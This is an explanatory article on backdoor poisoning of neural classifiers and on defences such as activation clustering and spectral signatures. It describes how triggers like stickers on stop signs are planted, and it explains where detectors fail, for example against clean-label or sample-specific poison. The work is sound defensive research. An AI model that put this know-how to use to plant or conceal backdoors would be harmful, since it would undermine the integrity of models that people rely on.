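# Detecting poisoned training examples and triggered inputs: activation clustering, spectral signatures and related backdoor defences

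## How a backdoor is planted and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with a small part of the training data, which they can do without access to the model. Since the late 2010s, researchers have developed methods for finding signs of tampering in the training data, in the inputs to a running model, or in the trained model itself.

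In the standard example of a backdoor, the target is a neural network that classifies images of road signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. An attacker copies some photographs of stop signs, adds a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, labels the copies "speed limit" and slips them into the training set. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. Because the unaltered stop signs are still labelled "stop", the yellow square is what distinguishes the altered copies, and the network learns to associate it with the speed-limit label. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if someone puts a similar yellow sticker on it.

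Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built this system from 8,612 images of US traffic signs. Their model classified 90.3% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. They also put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They assumed the attacker was a company that trains the model for a customer and can alter anything it likes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, kept the stickers but assumed a weaker attacker, who supplies some of the images and labels and has no control over the training. This attacker could be a dishonest crowdworker or a compromised data source.

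The stickered images in the training set are poisoned examples. Their source class is "stop", and their target class, the label the attacker wants, is "speed limit". A stickered sign that a car encounters on the road after training is a triggered input. It may look like a poisoned example, but it reaches the model without a label or several thousand other signs to compare it with. Triggers can also be text. Chen and colleagues also added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, and the classifier trained on them misclassified any positive review with that signature.

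### Why test accuracy misses it

Developers normally test a classifier on images it has not seen in training. Those images contain no stickers, so the test doesn't activate the backdoor. The yellow-square model in *BadNets* averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports results for six established attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model trained on clean data scored 92.0% on clean images. The backdoored models scored between 91.5% and 92.1%, but they assigned 89% to 99.9% of triggered images to the target class.

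In the yellow-square model, average accuracy hides a drop on the speed-limit class from 88.3% to 82.9%, which was partly offset by a gain on warning signs. A user would need to compare the model with one trained on clean data to notice the drop, and low accuracy on one class can have many causes other than an attack. Testing with the trigger would show whether the model has a backdoor, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

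### Feature vectors, mean and covariance

Many detectors therefore examine the model's internal computation rather than its answers. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. An image's feature vector is the list of all the activations it produces in one chosen layer. A common choice, used in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), is the penultimate layer, just before the network turns its features into class scores. In the small digit-reading network of *BadNets*, that layer has 512 neurons, so every image becomes a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together.

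We have reason to expect poison to show up in a model's activations. In their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for visual patterns) that fired only when the trigger was present.

To see how the statistics work, suppose the layer has just two neurons, one that responds to printed digits and another that responds to yellow squares. Ten training images are labelled "speed limit". Eight are real speed-limit signs, each with the feature vector (5, 0), and two are stop signs with a yellow square sticker, each with the feature vector (0, 5).

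- The mean is the average of each number taken separately, here (4, 1).
- The variance of a number is its average squared distance from its mean. For the digit neuron, eight images lie 1 away and two lie 4 away, so the variance is (8 × 1 + 2 × 16) / 10 = 4. The yellow neuron also has a variance of 4.
- The covariance of two numbers measures whether they move together. For each image, multiply the two distances from the mean, keeping their signs, and average the products: (8 × (1 × −1) + 2 × (−4 × 4)) / 10 = −4. The minus sign means that when one neuron is above its average, the other is below.

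Without the two poisoned images, both variances and the covariance would be zero.

The covariance matrix collects all of these figures in a table, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For 512 neurons it has 512 rows and 512 columns. If h is an example's feature vector and μ is the mean, the matrix is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the examples. It also gives the variance of any linear combination of the neurons' activations. Here the yellow activation minus the digit activation has variance 4 + 4 − 2 × (−4) = 16, while their sum has variance 4 + 4 + 2 × (−4) = 0, so all the spread in this class lies along a single direction, from the clean images to the poisoned ones.

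Clean images of real signs differ in lighting, angle and wear, and this variation can obscure whatever the poison adds. Several of the best-known detectors depend on latent separability, the assumption that the clean and poisoned examples of the target class still form distinct groups in feature space.

### Kinds of poisoning

The amount of poison matters to every detector, and papers report it either as a share of the target class or as a share of the whole training set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with 250 poisoned images. They call this 5% because each class has 5,000 training images, but it is about 0.5% of the whole training set. For a detector that examines each class separately, the share within the target class, written ε, is the one that matters. Nobody has found a universal minimum amount of poison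 needed to plant a backdoor. With 250 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues got their models to assign close to 90% of triggered inputs to the target class, whereas Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor with their traffic-sign data when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned.

In the stop-sign attack, the labels are false, and anyone who looks at the altered images can see that. Papers call such attacks dirty-label or corrupted-label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score how well the labels fitted in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images with the worst scores included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

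A clean-label attack leaves every altered example with its correct label, so checking the labels reveals no errors. These attacks are harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues only stamped a trigger on correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack mostly failed, even with a quarter of the class poisoned. The network could recognise those images from their ordinary content, so training did little to link the trigger to the class. Successful clean-label attacks also alter the images to make their ordinary content less reliable for identifying the class. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, who has no control over labelling. Because the poisoned examples belong to the target class, a detector cannot find them by looking for images from another class, such as stop signs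 labelled as speed limits.

Attacks also differ in which inputs the trigger affects. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from one class, or a few. The stop-sign attack is probably not source-specific, even though all its poison comes from stop signs. Tang and colleagues poisoned a German traffic-sign set with 200 images from a single class, 0.5% of the data. The trigger then moved 99.6% of images from that class to the target, but it also moved 54.6% of images taken from all classes together. The network had learned to react to the trigger largely regardless of the rest of the image. They also built a source-specific backdoor, with a success rate of 97% on the source class and 12.1% on the others. Its poisoned examples are harder to tell from clean ones, because the network's reaction depends on the content of the image as well as on the trigger.

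The yellow square is the same on every sign. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) points out that most early attacks used a fixed trigger like this, and introduces one that varies from image to image. Sample-specific triggers are a problem for any defence that relies on finding one pattern and recognising it elsewhere.

Some backdoors involve no poisoned data. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who edit a finished model's weights before passing it on, and others who flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. A detector that searches the training set cannot find these backdoors.

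### Three things to inspect

A defender can check the training set for poisoned examples (dataset-level detection), an input to a running model for a trigger (input-level detection), or a trained model for a backdoor (model-level detection). The literature does not use these names consistently. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses "data level" for the inspection of incoming inputs, while *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "data-level" for methods that clean the training set.

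Dataset-level detection needs the labelled training data and, for methods that use feature vectors, a model trained on that data whose activations the defender can read. In practice, the defender is therefore whoever trains the model. Other requirements vary. Chen and colleagues' method needs no trusted data, which they count as a main advantage because an earlier set of defences for handwritten digits had assumed 10,000 to 60,000 verified images. Tran and colleagues' method needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The detector *SCR* (2026) assumes that the defender has a small clean reference set, meaning labelled examples known to be unpoisoned, but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate or whether the data is poisoned at all. How hard it is to obtain a clean set depends on the application. A person can easily check a few hundred road signs by eye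 but might miss a clean-label attack on medical scans.

Input-level detection happens while the model is in use, so it has to be quick. Guo and colleagues note that a detector in a self-driving car must produce its result in time for the car to act on it. The defender may also have no training data. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) sorts these defenders by access. White-box defenders can read the model's weights and perhaps the training data. Grey-box defenders have partial access, such as some of the weights, some validation data or a substitute model. Black-box defenders can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The paper's method is black-box and does not need a clean reference set.

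Model-level detection suits someone who has downloaded a finished model and cannot see how its makers trained it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers such a defender, who has a language model from a public repository and can only send it text and read the replies. The image-model detector that Yu and colleagues call "data-free" requires more access to the model. Their defender has no images, clean or poisoned, but must be able to feed numbers directly into the network's final layers, which a customer using the model through a web service cannot do.

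### How papers score a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples, or of triggered inputs, that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Qi and colleagues call these the elimination rate and the sacrifice rate, because their defender deletes whatever the detector flags. For model-level detectors, both rates are shares of whole models, which is one reason why figures from different levels are hard to compare.

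A detector with a low false positive rate can still flag more clean examples than poisoned ones, because poisoned examples are rare. If a dataset has 250 poisoned images and 50,000 clean ones, a detector with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 240 poisoned images and 2,500 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged images is poisoned. A defender who only wants to discard suspicious data may accept losing the clean images, but a flag would be weak evidence for accusing whoever supplied a particular image.

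Ten poisoned images also remain, and the defender cannot tell from the two rates whether ten are enough to plant the backdoor. Researchers therefore often delete the flagged examples, train a new model on the rest and test it. Clean accuracy after retraining, the new model's accuracy on ordinary test images, shows how much the deletions reduced accuracy. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, shows whether the backdoor survived. Turner and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class when they calculate this rate. Abbasi and colleagues' formula includes them, so with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10%.

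The share of poisoned examples a detector removes is a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, one detector removed 63.5% of the poisoned examples from one attack, and the retrained model sent 1.1% of triggered inputs to the target class. Against another attack, it removed 87.8% of the poisoned examples, but the retrained model still sent 72.4% of triggered inputs to the target class.

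## Activation clustering: splitting each class in two

Activation clustering is one of the simplest ways to look for poisoned examples in a training set. Chen and colleagues, who developed it at IBM, reasoned that a backdoored network gives real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label, but recognises the real signs by features it has learned for that class and the stickered ones by the features of a stop sign combined with the sticker. Their activations should therefore differ. When the researchers plotted the activations of three poisoned classes in three dimensions, each class fell into two distinct groups, while a class of film reviews that they had not poisoned did not.

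### From training data to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, including any poison. They then run every training example through the trained network and record its feature vector from the penultimate layer. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues got better results from this layer alone than from several layers combined. They suggest that the early layers respond to simple visual features that have little to do with the poison and mostly add noise.

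Next, the defender sorts the feature vectors by class and examines each class separately. The paper's text groups the examples by their training label, while its pseudocode groups them by the class the network predicts. The two groupings are nearly the same if the network fits its training data almost perfectly. But if the network still classifies some stickered stop signs as "stop", grouping by prediction puts those images among the clean stop signs, and a search of the speed-limit class will miss them. Grouping by label keeps them in the speed-limit class, because that is how they are labelled.

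The defender then reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions, because distances separate near points from far ones less clearly as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which replaces the activations with a few weighted combinations of them, chosen to be as statistically independent as possible. ICA worked better for them than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the combinations with the most variance. They kept ten components, but six and fourteen worked about as well.

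The last step is 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points, until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres. In the two-neuron example, with eight clean images at (5, 0) and two poisoned images at (0, 5), the best solution puts one centre on each group. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering algorithms, but 2-means was the best for speed and accuracy.

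The 2-means algorithm always returns two clusters, even when a class contains no poison. It might, for example, split a clean class into bright and dark photographs. The defender therefore cannot tell from the clustering alone whether anyone has tampered with the class, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which clusters, if any, to treat as poison.

### Three rules for judging a cluster

Chen and colleagues propose three rules. The one that takes the most computation is exclusionary reclassification, in which the defender trains a second network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the excluded images. If those images are real speed-limit signs, the second network should recognise most of them, because it has learned from the other speed-limit signs. If they are stickered stop signs, it should label most of them "stop", because it has not learned to associate the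 sticker with speed limits.

Let l be the number of removed images that the second network assigns to their own label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as poison if l/p is below a threshold, 1 by default, and that class is then the suspected source.

Suppose the defender removes 200 images labelled "speed limit". The second network classifies 12 of them as speed-limit signs, 180 as stop signs and 8 as warning signs. The ratio is 12/180, or about 0.07, so the cluster is probably poison made from stop signs. If the network had classified 180 as speed-limit signs, 12 as warning signs and 8 as stop signs, the ratio would be 180/12 = 15, and the defender would keep the images.

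This rule needs an extra training run for each cluster the defender checks. It also needs the cluster to contain nearly all the poison. If many stickered stop signs remain in the training set, the second network can learn the backdoor too, and will then label the removed ones "speed limit", which makes them look legitimate. If the defender instead removes the real speed-limit signs and leaves the poison, the second network has only stickered stop signs as examples of the speed-limit class. It will probably misclassify the real signs, and the rule will flag them. So the defender should normally test the smaller cluster, on the assumption that most of the class is clean.

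The relative-size rule requires no retraining. In the experiments, 2-means almost always put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters, so a class with 15% poison split roughly 15/85. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class can therefore flag any cluster that contains less than 20% of the class.

The third rule uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters fits the data. For each example i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b(i) its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's score is

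s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

and the score of the class is the average over all its examples. It can range from −1 to 1. An image with an average distance of 4 to its own cluster and 5 to the other scores (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. If the class has a high score, two clusters describe it well, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison. If the score is low, the defender treats the whole class as clean.

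Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or one based on trusted clean data if the defender has any. At 0.10, a typical example is only about 10% closer to its own cluster than to the other, so the rule depends on a small difference between classes that all separate rather weakly. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, another way to compare one cluster with two, but it was largely unsuccessful.

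### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

In the MNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a "4" and a 9 became a "0". Every class was a target. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. The same procedure run on the raw pixels instead of the activations was 58.6% accurate.

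Accuracy is a generous measure here because a detector that flags nothing would score 90%. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and doesn't count clean images correctly left unflagged. It was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for raw pixels. For four of the ten digits, clustering the pixels gave an F1 score below 1%, so the flagged cluster contained almost no poison. Raw pixels worked much better when a third of each class was poisoned, with an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 86.4%.

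The MNIST figures are flawed because the accuracy and F1 score for activation clustering on the digits 0, 2 and 6 are consistent with each other only if about 30% or more of the class was poisoned. These scores may come from a different run. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the paper reports nearly identical results at 10%, 15% and 33% poisoning.

The road sign images came from the LISA dataset, cropped from video taken from a moving car and sorted into five broad classes. The method found all the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. It also separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly in the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, where it split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The smaller cluster, about 9% of the class, held the positive reviews with the "travelerthehorse" signature.

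A person can check such a result before deleting anything. For images, the software can make a mosaic of each cluster or average its images into one picture. A mosaic of stop signs with Post-it notes is easy to recognise in a class of speed-limit signs. For the reviews, Chen and colleagues used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. The larger cluster's topics included "bad", "dull" and "never", while the smaller cluster's included "good", "fun" and the signature. One review in the smaller cluster began "Best indie of the year, so far".

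*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* also reports tests on classes with several natural subgroups, which 2-means might separate instead of the poison. One test merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. Another used both stop signs and speed-limit signs to poison the warning-sign class, which includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. Detection accuracy was 99.9% for the digits and 100% for the signs.

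Their explanation is that a network must learn to tell 6s from 7s when the two have different labels, but need not learn to tell 7s from 8s when they share one. Poisoned images made from 6s should therefore keep much of what distinguishes a 6. A plot of the 7+ class supports this. The poisoned images lay close to real 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated from one another.

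### How well the three rules work

These results mostly measure whether 2-means can separate poison the researchers know is there. To test the decision rules, Chen and colleagues compared ten classes with and without poison. The poisoned share was 15% for the digits and the speed-limit signs, 30% for the warning signs and about 9% for the reviews.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | l/p, poisoned | l/p, clean |
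|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed limit | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
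| Warning | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

The paper says poisoned classes have "consistently higher" silhouette scores than the same classes without poison. This is wrong for the warning signs, which score 0.09 with or without poison, and the difference is only 0.02 for digit 2 and the speed-limit signs. A threshold of 0.12 would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes without any false alarms, but choosing it requires seeing the results first. A threshold of 0.10 would flag three clean classes, and 0.15 would miss at least three poisoned ones.

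Clustering put all the poison among the warning signs in one cluster and all the real warning signs in the other. But both groups were varied, which probably made the distances within each cluster large and kept the silhouette score low. A defender using this rule would therefore have kept the poison.

The relative-size rule has trouble with the same class. A cut-off at 20% catches nine poisoned classes and raises no false alarms, but misses the warning signs, whose smaller cluster holds 29%. Raising the cut-off to 35% catches all ten, but also flags 30% of the clean 4s and 30% of the clean 7+ class. A defender could hardly distinguish those two clean classes from the poisoned warning signs by size alone.

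Exclusionary reclassification gets all twenty cases right by a wide margin. The highest ratio for a poisoned class is 0.13, and the lowest for a clean class is 3.54. Some of these ratios conflict with other figures in the paper. For the clean warning signs, the paper reports that the second network assigned 100% of the removed images to their own label, but a ratio of 5.83 means that at most 85% kept it. The verdicts don't depend on the exact ratios, though. In every clean class, more than half of the removed images kept their label, so l/p must be above 1. In every poisoned class, 5% or fewer kept their label and at least 45% went to the source class, so l/p must be below 1.

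Chen and colleagues conclude that exclusionary reclassification is the best of the three rules, and their data support this. However, ten classes from three small datasets are not much evidence for a particular threshold, and all the poison had false labels. The rule is based on whether a fresh network would assign the images to another class, so it may well miss clean-label poison.

### Repairing the model

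Chen and colleagues suggest a faster repair than deleting the poison and retraining from scratch. The defender relabels the poisoned examples with their source class and continues training the existing network on them. Training on stickered stop signs labelled "stop" teaches the network to ignore the sticker.

The repair was tested on an MNIST model with 33% poison. Before it, the error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered test images was between 31% and 35% for every digit, about as expected if a third of the images carried the trigger and the model misclassified nearly all of those. Afterwards, no digit had an error rate above 1.6%. The repair took 14 passes through the relabelled images, whereas training from scratch took 80 through the full dataset. If the relabelled images made up a third of the data, the repair needed about a seventeenth of the computation.

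The test was easy because detection on MNIST was almost perfect and the poison in each target class came from a single source class. A detector with more false positives would lead the defender to mislabel clean images. If the poison in a class came from 4s, 5s and 6s, giving the whole cluster its most common source label would mislabel many of the images, so the defender would have to relabel them one at a time, for instance with the second network's predictions.

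### Different versions in current software

IBM Research announced in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* that the method was now part of the toolbox, an open-source Python library. The library's page on the download tracker pepy.tech, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, shows 1.9 million total downloads and lists version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest.

The current version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox differs from the procedure in the paper. The documentation page for the toolbox's poison detectors, *art.defences.detector.poison*, lists k-means as the only clustering algorithm, but users can choose the number of clusters and can reduce the dimensions of the activations with ICA, PCA or t-SNE, a method designed mainly for drawing plots. The page lists two automatic decision rules. One, called "smaller", treats the cluster with fewer examples as poison, and the other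 uses the distance between the clusters. The page does not list the silhouette score as an option.

The "smaller" rule, as documented, has no threshold, so it would flag part of every class, poisoned or not. In Chen and colleagues' ten clean classes, it would have flagged between 30% and 47% of the examples. Exclusionary reclassification can further check suspicious clusters and relabel those that fail, but its threshold is unset by default, so a user who wants the rule that performed best in the original experiments has to choose a value.

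Other libraries implement the method differently. TrojanVision's *training_filtering* uses ICA with ten components and, by default, combines two of the original rules. It flags a cluster only if the silhouette score is high enough (the threshold is 0.1) and the cluster contains less than 35% of the class. On the figures in the table above, these settings would catch eight or nine of the ten poisoned classes, depending on how the software treats digit 2's score of exactly 0.10. They would miss the warning-sign class and raise one false alarm, on the clean 7+ class. BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks and defences for comparing methods, reduces the activations with PCA, which Chen and colleagues found less effective than ICA. Two papers reporting results for "activation clustering" may therefore have tested quite different detectors, and their results are hard to interpret without the decision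 rule and its threshold.

The later paper *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* replaces both the clustering and the decision rule. It groups examples by how densely they lie together, so it does not force every class into two parts. To judge a cluster, it adds the features of a representative example to those of clean examples and checks whether the network then misclassifies them, rather than using the cluster's size or silhouette score.

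### What the method assumes

The size and silhouette rules assume that poison is a minority of the class. This is reasonable for many datasets, but it could fail for a rare class whose examples come mostly from one contributor. If an attacker supplied 60% of the images labelled "speed limit", both rules would flag the real signs as suspicious.

They also assume that clean classes have no small, distinctive subgroup. Suppose 10% of the speed-limit signs are electronic displays photographed at night. The network may well represent them differently from painted signs, and 2-means could put them in a separate cluster. The relative-size rule would then flag them, and deleting them would leave the model without examples of these unusual signs. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that networks need not learn the differences within a class, but their clean 4s and 7+ digits split 30/70, so such differences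 do affect the clusters.

Exclusionary reclassification offers some protection, since a second network trained on painted signs may still recognise an electronic one, but this isn't guaranteed. When Chen and colleagues removed a cluster of clean 5s, the second network classified only 57% of them as 5s. The cluster passed because the network spread the remaining images over several other digits. If the network had assigned most of the removed images to a single wrong class, the rule would have flagged the cluster as poisoned.

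Every version of the method also relies on latent separability. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who doesn't control training to break this assumption, but they called for further work. Later studies found cases where the method fails. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), for example, silhouette scores for image sets with triggered inputs overlapped with those for sets without them.

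Finally, the class must contain enough poison for 2-means to place one of its two centres there. The smallest share in the original experiments was about 9%, in the film reviews, and the road-sign tests used at least 15%. Tran and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 with only 5% of the target class poisoned. With so few poisoned images, 2-means may reduce the total squared distance more by dividing the many clean images than by isolating the poison. The share at which this happens depends on how far the poison is from the clean examples, relative to the spread of the clean examples. The theory of spectral signatures includes this calculation.

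## Spectral signatures: scoring examples along the main direction of variation

Activation clustering splits a class into two groups, and the defender must accept or reject each group as a whole. Spectral signatures, the other classic detector, gives every example its own score. Tran and colleagues based it on a result from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data. If a small group of points lies far enough from the rest, it increases the spread of the data in its direction. The defender can therefore find the direction in which a class is most spread out and check which examples lie furthest from the centre along it.

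### From feature vectors to scores

As with activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records a feature vector h for every training example. They then repeat four steps for each class:

1. Subtract the class mean μ from every feature vector, and stack the results in a matrix M with one row per example and one column per neuron.
2. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the rows of M vary most. This is the top right singular vector of M, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition (SVD) produces it. It is also the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix.
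3. Give each example the score ((h − μ) · v)², its squared distance from the mean as measured along v.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the class is thought to contain.

Finally, the defender throws the first network away and trains a new one from scratch on the remaining data.

In the two-neuron example, the class mean is (4, 1). Subtracting it puts the eight real speed-limit signs at (1, −1) and the two stickered stop signs at (−4, 4). All the variation lies along v = (1, −1)/√2, so the real signs score ((1 + 1)/√2)² = 2 and the stickered ones score ((−4 − 4)/√2)² = 32. The poisoned images score higher because they are the minority, and the class mean lies closer to the majority. Since 20% of the class is poisoned, the defender deletes 30% of it, or three images: the two stickered signs and one real one.

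The score squares the projection because a singular vector has no fixed sign. If v is a solution, so is −v, so the poisoned examples can fall on either the positive or the negative side. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence that reuses the method, leaves out the square and flags examples whose projection is well above the mean. This works only if the software first picks the sign that puts the poisoned examples on the positive side.

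A conference reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper asked whether SVD would be too slow for large datasets. It need not be, because the defender needs only one singular vector and can approximate it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by M and its transpose. A full decomposition is harder to compute. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, had to switch to another software routine when the usual one ran out of memory on a matrix of about 5,000 by 8,192.

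### Guessing the amount of poison

The method does not test whether a class is poisoned. It deletes a fixed number of examples, so the defender has to guess ε, the poisoned share of the target class, in advance. Deleting 1.5 times the guessed share leaves some room for error. If the true share is 6% and the defender guesses 4%, they delete 6% of the class and can still remove all the poison, provided it has the highest scores. If they guess 2%, they delete 3%, and at least half the poison remains.

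Guessing too high a number of poisoned images makes the algorithm delete more clean data. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the algorithm deletes the same share of every class. Suppose someone adds 250 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class. Even if the defender guesses that number correctly, the algorithm deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set.

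The deletions did little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' retrained networks classified between 92.2% and 93.0% of clean test images correctly, against 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. When Qi and colleagues ran the method on unpoisoned data, it deleted 15% of the images and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. Average accuracy may understate the damage, though, because the deleted images are not a random sample. In a clean class, v describes ordinary variation, and the images at its extremes are unusual, such as the electronic speed-limit signs photographed at night.

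By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox assumes that 33% of the data is poisoned and removes 1.5 times that share, or about half of every class. For models of computer code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that deleting 15% of the data usually worked better than deleting 10%.

### How poison changes the covariance

The theory behind the method begins with the covariance matrix of a class that contains both clean and poisoned examples. Let D be the distribution of the clean feature vectors, with mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and let W be the distribution of the poisoned ones, with mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The whole class has the mixture distribution F = (1 − ε)D + εW.

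The mean of the mixture is μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W. Subtracting it from each group's mean gives

μ_D − μ_F = εΔ and μ_W − μ_F = −(1 − ε)Δ.

With ε = 5%, the class mean is 5% of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one.

The covariance matrix of the class measures spread around μ_F, not around each group's own mean. This adds ε²ΔΔᵀ to the spread of the clean examples and (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ to that of the poisoned ones, where ΔΔᵀ is a matrix that has variance only along the line between the two means. Weighting the groups by their sizes gives

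Σ_F = (1 − ε)(Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ) + ε(Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ) = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the ordinary variation within each group. The third is the extra variance created by the gap Δ between the groups' means. Along Δ, it equals ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the gap. In the two-neuron example, Δ is (5, −5), so ‖Δ‖² is 50 and the extra variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8. The average score in that class is also 8, since there is no other variation.

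The extra variance grows with the square of the gap but only roughly in proportion to ε. With a tenth as many poisoned examples, the gap therefore has to be about three times as long to add the same variance.

### How large the gap must be

Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if a single cut-off along v separates nearly all of the two groups. Formally, there must be a distance t > 0 for which

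The probability over D that |(X − μ_F) · v| > t is less than ε, and the probability over W that |(X − μ_F) · v| < t is less than ε.

When ε is 5%, the definition allows fewer than 5% of the clean examples to lie beyond the cut-off and fewer than 5% of the poisoned ones to lie inside it. Almost 2ε of the class could therefore be beyond the cut-off, half of it clean. Deleting 1.5ε of the class is a practical choice that does not follow from the definition.

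Their main lemma gives a condition for separability. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then the groups are ε-spectrally separable if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

At ε = 5%, the two means must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. These distances are large, since hardly any points in a bell-shaped distribution lie more than 4σ from the mean.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that v points roughly along Δ. By definition, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Ordinary variation contributes at most σ² to the variance along v, and the lemma's condition makes σ² small by comparison. The rest must come from the poison term, which is large only if v points nearly along Δ. The algebra gives (v · Δ)² ≥ (2/3)‖Δ‖² ≥ 4σ²/ε, so the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

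The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. For a distribution of any shape, at most a fraction σ²/k² of a group is further than k from the group's mean. Setting k = σ/√ε makes that fraction ε, so nearly all the examples in each group, clean and poisoned, are within σ/√ε of their group's mean. The two means are twice that distance apart, so a cut-off between them can separate nearly all the clean examples from nearly all the poisoned ones.

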